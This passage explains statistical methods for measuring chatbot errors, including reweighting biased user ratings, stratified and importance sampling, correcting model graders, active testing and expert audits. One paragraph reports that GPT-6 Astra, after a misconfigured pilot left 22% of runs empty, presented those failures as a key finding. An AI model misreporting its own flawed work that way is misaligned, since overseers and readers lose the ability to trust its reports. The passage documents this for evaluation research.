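The informed model's uncertainty estimates were also reasonable. In its main test, it estimated that 55% of answers were good, with a 95% range from 38% to 72%. The range included the true share in all 50 simulations at the same setting.

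The extra knowledge was unusually accurate, though, because the 7% figure is exactly the average rate at which the simulated users rated good answers. Programmers at Google rated only 0.6% of turns, so a developer there would need very different figures. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend setting these figures from the product's own ratings, and suggest a shortcut that assumes about half of all answers are good.

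For the chatbot with 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, the shortcut implies that users rate 0.8% of the 5,000 answers assumed to be good and 1.2% of the 5,000 assumed to be bad. Putting those rates back into the calculation gives an estimate of 50% good answers, whatever the true share. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the method isn't circular, because it treats the rates as loose guides and allows for a wide range around them. This is a fair defence of the range, but it doesn't justify the estimate at its centre.

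The researchers also dropped the 49% of answers that the software could not assign to a topic. Some of these were probably on unusual subjects, which are the hardest to cover. The simulated users never mistook a bad answer for a good one, and GPT-4's scores stood in for correctness, so the experiment tests only whether a developer can correct for missing ratings.

### Learning from copied answers

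The example from Wang, Yang and colleagues showed how little we can sometimes learn from an uncopied answer. They developed ImplicitRM to train a reward model on records of what users copy. It divides answers into four groups.

| | User tends to act | User doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfied** | Copies the answer | Likes it but doesn't copy it |
| **Dissatisfied** | Would have copied a good answer | Wouldn't have copied it anyway |

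The developer can identify only the answers in the top left group. For the rest, ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each group. If y is the chance that the user is satisfied and t is the chance that they act, then for an answer nobody copied,

**P(satisfied) = y × (1 − t) / (1 − y × t)**

With the earlier figures for factual answers (y = 80% and t = 60%), this probability is about 62%, so the reward model treats an uncopied answer as 62% of a liked example and 38% of a disliked one. Training alternates between estimating these probabilities and using them to improve separate predictors of satisfaction and action.

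Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets that already had quality or safety scores. The table shows R², the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Treat uncopied as disliked | Standard inverse propensity weighting | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
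| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on every dataset, although some competitors had a lower average error on two of them. Standard weighting was little or no better than the crudest approach, because it still treated uncopied answers as disliked. The researchers also used the reward models to train small language models. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, 93% of one model's responses were safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% after training with the crudest approach. Another language model judged the responses.

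In these experiments, the researchers simulated users' copying by turning the datasets' scores into liked and disliked answers and then hiding some of the likes at random. As they describe it, a user's chance of acting depended on whether the user was satisfied but not on the kind of answer. The tests therefore don't reproduce the difference between factual and conversational answers that the method was designed to handle.

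Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. That is a large assumption, because the data only record how often users copy, which is y × t. If users copy 30% of one kind of answer, they might like 60% and copy half of those, or like 30% and copy all of them. Swapping the two predictors would fit the copying data equally well. The method also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, the user's tendency to act is unrelated to their satisfaction. ImplicitRM may separate satisfaction from the tendency to act well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

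### Errors that weighting misses

All these methods reweight cases the developer has observed, so they can't recover a type of error that nobody has reported. Where the propensity is zero, as with hospital software that has no feedback button, no reports will ever arrive.

A low propensity is a problem even when it is known. The earlier type of error occurs 50 times a month and has a propensity of 0.2%, so in 90% of months the developer would receive no reports and estimate that there were no errors. In most other months, they would receive one report and estimate 500 errors. These estimates average 50, so they are unbiased, but none is close to the true number.

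When users' willingness to rate an answer depends on its quality, the developer needs information from outside the ratings to set the weights. Without it, the developer can still check how much a conclusion depends on the propensity. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a method that assumes a limit on how far the true propensities are from the estimated ones, then trains the model for the worst case within that limit. In the example of the 20 expert reports, a developer who trusted the 0.2% figure only to within a factor of two would estimate between 5,000 and 20,000 errors. Allowing for chance as well would widen the range to roughly 3,000 to 31,000 errors, or from about 6% to more than 60% of expert queries.

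Even perfect weights only recover the ratings users would have given if everyone had responded. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrong answers about pensions, weighting would turn the eight thumbs-up and two thumbs-down into 800 and 200, and the model would look 80% accurate.

Some researchers try to correct for mistaken ratings as well as missing ones. In *CausalRM* (2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes. They use propensities to correct for users' tendency to rate what they feel strongly about, and change the training objective to allow for feedback that doesn't match users' true preferences. They report gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety benchmarks. But the method aims to recover users' true preferences, which may favor a wrong answer.

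The earlier paper by Li and colleagues, which shares some of CausalRM's authors, shows the assumptions such a correction can require. It uses the same relationship as the earlier formula for the share of thumbs-up, where a is the chance that users approve a good answer and b the chance that they approve a bad one. To find a and b from the ratings alone, Li and colleagues assume that both are the same for every case, and that the data include at least one case that is certainly good and one that is certainly bad. Then a is the highest approval rate their model predicts for any case, and b is the lowest.

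This may be reasonable for films, where a wrong rating might come from carelessness or from other people's opinions. It is much less plausible for chatbots, because users approve some errors far more often than others. Suppose the lowest approval rate is 5%, for code that crashes at once, and the highest is 95%. On questions about medicines, 20% of the answers are wrong, but users approve 90% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones. The developer sees 94% approval and, using 5% for b, concludes that only about 1% of the answers are wrong. Someone who knows the correct doses has to check answers that users approved to find the right b for medicines.

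## Choosing which answers to review

A developer can avoid relying on user complaints by choosing answers to review at random. If a random number generator picks one answer in a thousand, an answer that gave a wrong dose the patient believed is as likely to be chosen as one with code that crashed immediately. Random selection makes the expected covariance between an answer's quality and its selection zero in the earlier formula for the bias of an average rating. An audit is a review of answers chosen by the developer or an outside body rather than by users' complaints. The calculations below assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

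### Dividing 1,000 reviews

In the invented example, a model answers 950,000 everyday questions and 50,000 expert queries. It gets 5% of the everyday questions and 20% of the expert queries wrong, which is 5.75% overall. Suppose the developer can afford 1,000 reviews. A simple random sample, in which every answer has the same chance of selection, would contain about 50 expert queries and 10 expert errors. If a group has an error rate p and n reviews, the typical distance between the estimated and true rates is

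**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

For 50 expert queries, this is 5.7 percentage points, so the developer could easily get an estimate of 14% or 26%.

In a stratified sample, the developer decides how many answers to draw from each group. An even split gives 500 expert queries and about 100 expert errors, and cuts the standard error of the expert error rate to 1.8 points. But it also reduces the number of everyday reviews from 950 to 500, which raises the standard error of the everyday error rate from 0.7 to 1.0 points.

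The developer also has to recombine the groups. The even split produces about 125 errors in 1,000 reviews, or 12.5%, because expert queries make up half of the sample but only 5% of the questions. Weighting each group by its true share corrects this:

**0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%**

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, extends this to any sample with known selection probabilities. It weights each reviewed answer by one divided by its chance of selection. Here that chance is 1 in 1,900 for an everyday answer and 1 in 100 for an expert one, so 25 everyday errors stand for 47,500 and 100 expert errors for 10,000. This is inverse propensity weighting again, except that the developer doesn't have to estimate the probabilities because it set them.

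The earlier proof for known propensities shows that the estimate is right on average however the developer groups the answers, as long as each group gets at least one review. Poorly chosen groups only make the estimate less precise.

Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of reviews to make the overall estimate as precise as possible. Each group's reviews should be in proportion to

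**group size × √(p × (1 − p))**

The square root is the standard deviation within the group, so large and unpredictable groups get more reviews. In the example, Neyman's rule assigns 88 reviews to expert queries. The last three columns of the table show standard errors in percentage points.

| Division of 1,000 reviews | Expert queries reviewed | Expert error rate | Everyday error rate | Overall error rate |
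|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 50 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Even split | 500 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Neyman's rule | 88 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 0.72 |

Neyman's rule barely improves on simple random sampling here, and it leaves the expert rate poorly measured because expert queries have little effect on the overall rate. The allocation changes if the developer estimates total harm instead of the number of errors. If an expert error does ten times as much harm as an everyday one, the standard deviation for expert queries becomes ten times as large, and the rule assigns them 491 reviews. An even split is then close to ideal.

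The even split also takes much more time. If an everyday review takes five minutes and an expert review takes two hours, as in the earlier triage example, the simple random sample takes about 180 hours and the even split about 1,040.

The rule requires knowing the error rates that the review is supposed to find. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), and give each group reviews in proportion to its size. They may be too pessimistic, because a rough guess of the error rates is often enough. If the developer in the example guessed an expert error rate of 10% instead of 20%, the rule would assign 68 expert reviews instead of 88, and the standard error of the overall rate would still be 0.72 points.

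Sorting the questions is a bigger problem. Arena's labelling model found only 60% of "hard" prompts. If the developer's software recognised the same share of expert queries, the other 20,000 would end up in the everyday group, where only about ten of them would be reviewed. The overall estimate would remain unbiased, but the expert estimate would describe only the queries the software recognised.

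### Errors too rare for random review

If a type of error occurs in a share p of answers, the chance that n random reviews include at least one example is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If an error occurs in 1 of every 10,000 answers, a million answers contain about 100 such errors, but a random sample of 1,000 answers has only a 9.5% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% requires reviewing about 30,000 answers. This takes 2,500 hours at five minutes per answer. At two hours per answer, it takes 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person.

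User reports can do better in this case. If each of the 100 errors has a 0.2% chance of being reported, there is an 18% chance that at least one will be, almost twice the chance that 1,000 random reviews would find one. The developer would still have to recognise the report's importance among hundreds of other complaints.

If a sample of n answers contains no errors of a certain type, the rule of three lets the developer be 95% confident that the rate of that error is below 3/n. After 1,000 reviews without an example, the limit is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 errors in a million answers.

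Stratified sampling takes far fewer reviews to find an error if the developer knows which group of answers contains the errors. If all 100 errors are in answers to expert queries, 1 in 500 of those answers has an error. The 500 expert reviews in the even split then have a 63% chance of including at least one error, and about 1,500 expert reviews would have a 95% chance.

When software can recognise a failure, such as insecure code that fails an automatic test, developers can also generate answers themselves and direct the search towards failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts computing effort to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports estimates that track direct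 counts down to a few failures in 100,000 answers. With the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures in most of the tested cases. However, in the harder coding tests, some estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because a single rare failure dominated them. These methods also need someone to define the failure first.

### Giving suspicious answers a better chance

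Developers can also use probability-weighted sampling, or importance sampling, which gives answers that look likely to be wrong a higher chance of review. They again weight each reviewed answer by one divided by its chance of review.

Suppose software marks 10,000 of the million answers as suspicious, and these include 50 of the 100 rare errors. If the developer splits 1,000 reviews evenly between suspicious answers and the rest, the sample will contain 2.5 of the rare errors on average, compared with 0.1 in a simple random sample. To estimate the total, the developer counts each error found among the suspicious answers as 20 errors and each one found among the rest as 1,980. This estimate averages 100 over many samples. But in about 97% of samples, reviewers will find none of the 50 errors that the software missed, and the estimate will average about 50. In most of the remaining samples,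 it will be about 2,000.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined sampling by suspicion with stratified sampling, which divides cases into groups and samples from each. They tested this on six classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, their method's estimates from 100 reviews had an average squared error about a ninth of that from random sampling. On breast cancer data, weighting by suspicion alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Adding groups improved the result there but worsened it on another set of digits. Sampling by suspicion can save a great deal of work, but how much depends on how well the suspicion score matches the actual errors.

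### Why some unflagged answers need review

Reviewing only the answers that a user or a program has flagged causes a problem that medical researchers call verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so researchers have little information about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a study will overestimate the share of cases that the first test catches if only patients with a positive result get the definitive test.

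The same thing happens with chatbots. Suppose a model grader reads the million answers in the example and flags 60,000, and reviewers find that half of the flagged answers are wrong. The grader has then caught 30,000 errors. But

**share of errors caught = flagged errors / (flagged errors + unflagged errors)**

and reviews of flagged answers contain no information about the last number. If the other 940,000 answers include 3,000 errors, the grader catches 91% of all errors. If they include 27,500, as they do in the example, it catches 52%. Reviewing all 60,000 flagged answers would give the same results in both cases, and every error the reviewers confirmed would have a flag. A developer who calculated the share from these cases alone would get 100%.

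The developer therefore has to review some unflagged answers. A random sample of 500 would contain about 15 errors, which would suggest that the grader missed about 28,000. With so few errors in the sample, the 95% range for the share of errors the grader caught is wide, from about 40% to 65%.

In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction for medical studies in which some patients who test negative also get the definitive test. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, researchers calculate the proportion of verified patients with a given test result who have the disease, then apply that proportion to unverified patients with the same result. This assumes the true diagnoses are missing at random, given the test results. If the developer picks unflagged answers for review at random, the assumption is true by design.

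The correction still needs enough cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, a simulation study, found such corrections inadequate when there were few false negatives (ill patients who tested negative). If the developer reviewed only 20 unflagged answers, it would have a 55% chance of finding no errors and concluding that the grader missed none. If it found one error, it would estimate that the grader missed 47,000.

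*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had verification bias their authors had not recognised.

### Correcting a grader that reads everything

A model grader can judge every conversation at low cost, but its error rate may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference corrects it with a small random sample that people have also judged. For an average, the formula in Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, amounts to

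**estimate = grader's error rate for all answers − (grader's error rate − reviewers' error rate) in the sample**

Suppose the grader flags 6% of the million answers. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 63 and reviewers find 58 errors, so it overstates the sample's error rate by 0.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 6% gives a corrected estimate of 5.5%. This is the doubly robust formula from the last section, but the result no longer depends on who chose to leave a rating, because the developer selected the reviewed answers at random.

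The estimate is unbiased even if the grader is poor, but a poor grader may not save any work. The grader in the example misses almost half of the errors, and half of its flags are wrong. Its disagreements with the reviewers vary slightly more than the reviewers' own verdicts do, so using it makes the estimate less precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the grader's verdicts by a number λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 0 removes the grader's effect, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. The best value for this grader is about 0.47.

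The table compares it with a stronger grader that catches 80% of errors and whose flags are right 80% of the time.

| Method, with 1,000 reviews | Standard error of the overall error rate |
|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 0.74 points |
| Weak grader, λ = 1 | 0.76 points |
| Weak grader, best λ | 0.65 points |
| Strong grader, λ = 1 | 0.48 points |
| Strong grader, best λ | 0.45 points |

With the best λ, 1,000 reviews plus a weak grader give the same precision as about 1,300 reviews alone, or about 2,600 if the grader is strong. The savings may be smaller for rare errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which studies a related correction, found that graders helped most when about half of the answers were good.

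*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than human labels alone when there were very few of them, and its software requires at least 15 human labels. Developers should avoid correcting a grader with the same answers they used to train it. When *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested this with labels for only 10% of the data, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so about 58% of the time. Training on one part of the labelled data and correcting with another mostly solved the problem.

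### Active testing

A developer can also use a model to decide which answers people should review. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, proposed the following method:

1. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts how badly the tested model will do on each case.
2. The researchers draw a case at random, with a higher chance for cases where the surrogate expects a large error. Every case keeps a minimum chance.
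3. A person supplies the correct answer.
4. The researchers can retrain the surrogate with this answer before they draw the next case.
5. They weight the results to remove the bias towards difficult cases.

For example, suppose four answers do 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of harm, for a total of 10. If the chance of selection is proportional to harm, the worst answer has a 40% chance of being selected, and dividing its harm by that chance gives 4 / 0.4 = 10. The same calculation gives 10 for the other three answers, so a single review is enough to find the total. Nobody knows the harm in advance, but the closer the surrogate's predictions are to the actual harm, the fewer reviews the developer needs to estimate the total well.

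In tests on image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. Often, the surrogate was useful mainly because it made different mistakes from the tested model. For one network that classified pictures of clothing, choosing images by the network's own uncertainty worked worse than choosing them at random, and the best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler kind of program.

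In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama 2 and Gemma 3, two families of freely downloadable models. They gave the surrogate a few examples in its prompt and did not retrain it. On four text classification tasks, the typical error of their estimates was 32% lower than with random sampling. The method failed once because many of the labels were wrong. Of the 45 examples on which the tested model seemed to do worst, 75% were mislabeled. Because active testing selects examples the model seems to get wrong, it also tends to select those that reviewers mislabeled.

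These tasks had short answers from a fixed list. For longer answers, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that adapted versions of this method did not beat random sampling. When the surrogate was confident about a question that was difficult for the tested model, that question had a small chance of selection and a huge weight if selected. The researchers used stratified sampling instead. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much the meaning of its answers varied, and allocated reviews among the groups using an approximate form of Neyman's rule.

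On four benchmarks, Liu and colleagues needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for instance, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly sampled ones. This reduction is useful when experts must do the labeling, but finding very rare errors would still take too many labels to be practical. The benchmarks also had definite final answers that software could check, unlike many real conversations.

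### When the grader shares the model's mistake

Suppose a drug's recommended dose has changed, and neither the model nor its grader has learned the new one. The model gives the old dose 200 times in a million answers, and the grader approves it every time. A random sample of 1,000 human reviews has an 82% chance of including none of these answers. The correction would then miss the error, and the developer would have no sign that it exists. If half of the reviews instead went to answers the grader had flagged as suspect, the chance of including one of these answers would fall from 18% to about 10%.

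Adding more graders helps less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of r, then for estimating an average they are worth about

**k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent graders**

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten graders in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine graders, equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. A developer who treated unanimous approval as proof that an answer was correct would have accepted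 all of those mistakes.

This kind of blind spot can distort an audit, as credit card fraud data show. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the share of fraud among 142,404 transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. Their model gave 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraud. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, three methods that used the model to guide sampling produced 95% ranges that contained the true share only 63% to 82% of the time. The ranges from random sampling contained it 92% of the time, with or without the model's predictions as a correction.

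Wu and colleagues suspect that the guided samples often missed the frauds that the model had confidently overlooked. Missing them makes fraud look rarer than it is and the estimate look more certain. They did not prove this explanation, and the guided methods' ranges were reliable on the other seven datasets. But the expert errors that most need finding are more like the fraud data, since they are rare and a model may be confident about them.

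Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify mistakes that graders share. This works only if the set includes those mistakes, so the developer should choose examples from areas where they are likely. If all 200 wrong doses come from 2,000 questions about drugs with recently changed guidance, a pharmacist who reviews 30 of those answers at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one. The developer only needs to know that recent changes are a likely source of shared mistakes, not which doses are wrong.

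### Asking random users for ratings

Audits measure errors, but the developer may also want to know why users don't report them. To find out, it can ask a random group of users to rate the answers they receive, then have reviewers check the same answers.

Suppose the developer asks users to rate 500 randomly chosen expert answers, and every user responds. Reviewers find that 100 of the answers are wrong, and 20 of those have a thumbs-down, so the noticing probability is about 20%. Without requests, the developer received 20 reports for an estimated 10,000 expert errors, a propensity of 0.2%. Dividing this by the noticing probability gives a reporting probability of 1%, so users missed most of these errors and rarely reported the ones they noticed.

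Some people ignore requests. If only 60 of the 100 users with wrong answers respond and 12 of them click thumbs-down, the noticing probability could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, depending on how many of the other 40 noticed the error. However, requests can get much higher response rates than an ordinary rating button, as in the clinical genomics trial described earlier.

The developer can learn something about users who don't respond by randomly varying how hard it tries to reach them. Suppose a brief request gets a response from 30% of users, and 10% of those responses are thumbs-down. A more persistent request gets a response from 60%, and 14% are thumbs-down. If people who would answer the brief request also answer the persistent one and give the same ratings, 18% of the additional responses must be thumbs-down. The users who needed more persuasion are less satisfied, and the 40% who still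 didn't respond may be even less satisfied.

Asking users for feedback can also change how often they notice errors. Someone asked "Was this answer correct?" may check an answer they would otherwise have believed, which would make the estimated probability of noticing an error too high. A neutral request for a rating would reduce this problem but might not remove it.

### Answers outside the sample

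Random sampling covers only the conversations that the developer is allowed to read. If a hospital's contract keeps its conversations private, the developer can't sample them. The hospital could draw its own random sample, have its own clinicians review it and share only the number of errors in each group. Asking patients or staff to volunteer conversations would be easier, but would bring back the original selection bias.

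A sample of logs also leaves out questions that people have stopped asking, such as the solicitor's questions about Scottish leases. Refused questions are easier to deal with because the developer can draw a random sample of them, have the model answer them privately and send the answers to reviewers. For children's doses, this would show how many answers were correct without putting a child at risk, but not how often a parent would misread a correct one.

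## What expert reviewers find and miss

In a targeted expert audit, a developer picks a field where it expects serious errors and has specialists check the model's answers. A developer worried about kidney patients might ask a hospital pharmacist to review 60 answers about dialysis doses. If the developer draws the 60 at random from all such answers, the share that are wrong is a fair estimate of the model's error rate on questions about dialysis doses. To estimate how often the model is wrong overall, the developer would need a random sample of all its answers.

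Red-teamers, by contrast, try to make the model fail, for example by rewording a forbidden question until the model answers it. If the 400th attempt works, the developer knows that a determined attacker could succeed. The pharmacist reads ordinary questions, so 12 wrong doses out of 60 mean that ordinary users are getting wrong doses. The two methods can still involve similar judgements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried models on its staff's work and compares these trials to red-teaming, where people often rate a model's risks subjectively.

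### Paying people to find confident errors

A developer can only target fields where it already suspects errors. Researchers use the term "unknown unknowns" for unanticipated errors that a model makes with high confidence. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to look for them.

They tested a program that scans web pages for hate speech so that companies can avoid advertising next to it. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 pages contain any. If such a program is right about 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it missed. Reviewers can find errors faster by checking the pages the program is unsure about, but they will then overlook the ones it is confidently wrong about. The researchers used this procedure instead:

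1. A worker looks for a hateful page that the program will pass as harmless.
2. The system immediately shows the program's verdict, and the worker decides whether to submit the page.
3. Trusted reviewers check whether the page really is hateful.
4. If it is, the worker earns up to 50 cents, with the highest payments for the program's most confident mistakes.

An earlier version accepted any kind of error. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the program had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the program was wrong.

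The researchers compared the final version with the usual method, in which reviewers check random pages drawn evenly from each level of the program's confidence. They also ran both methods on a program that detects adult content.

| Share of checked pages that were errors | Hate speech | Adult content |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages from each confidence level | 9% | 16% |
| Pages that workers submitted | 27% | Over 25% |

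In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had classified the page as harmless with complete confidence. The errors also had features in common, since a new program trained on some of them could classify others fairly well. But that program did poorly on errors found by random review, and a program trained on the random-review errors did poorly on those the workers found. The two methods therefore seem to find different kinds of error.

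The 27% is the share of errors among pages that workers chose to submit after seeing the program's verdict, not the program's error rate. It depends on how skilled the workers were and how many pages they discarded first. A program that missed one hateful page in ten and another that missed one in 1,000 could both produce 27% if workers spent longer looking for the second program's mistakes. Inverse propensity weighting can't correct this, because nobody knows the chance that a worker would come across a particular page.

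### Letting software guide the search

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) let software choose the cases and asked people only to label them. In one test, they trained a program to tell cats from dogs using data in which all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. The program could then mistake a white dog for a cat with high confidence.

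Their method first groups the program's confident predictions, so that each group contains similar cases with similar confidence scores. It then has people check one case from each group. After that, it chooses the next group by

**priority = average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty**

The reward is higher when a check finds an error and lower when the check costs more. The bonus is larger for rarely checked groups, so the search returns to groups with high rewards without ignoring the others. In the pet test, the method often checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs but soon checked white cats less often, because the program's training data had included them.

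The researchers tested this method on the pet pictures and three collections of text, with a budget to label a fifth of the confident predictions. The method came closer to an ideal search than random checks did. It also did better than checking the least confident predictions or the cases least like the training data.

The method works only if errors cluster together and the software can describe what they have in common. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created such clusters themselves by removing certain kinds of case from the training data. The fourth was a more natural test, in which a program trained on reviews of electronics had to judge reviews of books.

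Guided search also distorts the apparent error rate. Suppose 1,000 chatbot answers fall into ten groups of 100, and 60 answers are wrong, 50 of them in one group. A random sample of 200 would contain about 12 errors. A search that checked all 100 answers in the worst group and 100 of the others would find about 51, or 26% of the answers checked, although the true rate is 6%. Because people check random cases within each group, the developer can correct most of this distortion by weighting each group's error rate by the group's size. Some distortion remains because earlier results influence how many cases people check in each group.

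Vandenhof and Law combined the two approaches. Their software generates simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then prompts people for counterexamples. A pharmacist might see the rule "the model labels this painkiller safe unless the question mentions an ulcer" and think of patients on blood thinners.

### Grading real work by hand

Experts can also assess whole pieces of work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. Six models each did 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and planning studies (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

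Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, with work that met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still consider this a failure, because they would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

One of the errors would have been easy for an outsider to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who had never run such an experiment might have found this interesting and clicked thumbs-up.

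Hong (2026) reports a second round of tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, covering those two newer models and four others. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Models probably do better on benchmarks partly because these often include only work that is easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues had pointed out in October.

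Hand grading is slow, so evaluations that rely on it usually have few tasks, which makes it hard to rank models of similar ability. Suppose one model scores an average of 10 points higher than another over 11 tasks, and the gap has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The standard error of the average gap is then about 7.5 points, so the true gap could easily be zero or 20 points.

People also judge the results of the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI models on freelance projects such as architecture and video. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design for which GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.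 A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the job. The center has built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, but it still considers human judges necessary.

### When the expert is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished physics calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average.

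The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

Mistakes like these limit the score a model can get. If 4 of the 50 reference solutions were wrong, a model that solved 49 problems correctly could score only 45 or 46. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors are really the experts' errors. An auditor who used such results for retraining would also teach the model the experts' mistakes.

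Chandra and colleagues found these mistakes by rechecking problems where the model and the specialist disagreed. If both had copied the same faulty formula from a published paper, they would have agreed, and nobody would have had a reason to check. Such a shared error is unlikely for most of the problems, because the answers were hard to guess. But some specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so their solutions were not always independent of a model's.

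Specialists also disagree, especially where the evidence is unclear. An article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a study in which annotators rarely agreed on whether tweets were hate speech. All the tweets contained words from a list of hateful terms, but a majority of annotators applied the label to only 5% of them. The annotators were not specialists, and doctors checking a standard dose would surely agree more often. But for questions with no settled answer, the measured error rate will depend on which experts the developer hires.

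Even one reviewer can be inconsistent. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one evening. A script showed that Schipper's standard had slipped by three quarters of a level. A developer can check for this by repeating some of the first answers at the end, without telling the reviewer.

### Checking the reviewers

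Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a reviewer recognises 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones. The reviewer will reject 40 wrong answers and about 48 right ones, so the measured error rate will be about 8.8% instead of the true 5%. Second opinions can remove many of a reviewer's mistakes.

If a second reviewer of the same ability independently checks the rejected answers, about 34 rejections will remain, and 32 of those will be real errors. The other 18 of the 50 errors will be missed, including ten that the first reviewer approved and the second never saw. To catch any of those ten, the second reviewer has to read some of the approved answers too.

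Reviewers should write down their own answer before reading the model's. Even then, a wrong answer with a convincing source may change their minds, as it did for some physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. Each reviewer should also give a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

Some answers can be checked by computation. Two correct physics formulas can look different, so Chandra and colleagues substituted numbers for the symbols and compared the results. For example, sin²x and 1 − cos²x both give about 0.415 when x is 0.7. The researchers preferred this to a model grader, which could have added its own errors. But formulas that aren't equivalent can also agree by coincidence, as x² and 2x do when x is 2. A question may also have more than one reasonable reading, and after the final runs the researchers found two problems that had not fully specified their conventions.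 In medicine, a computer can confirm that a dose is right for a patient's weight, but that check doesn't show whether the patient should take the drug at all.

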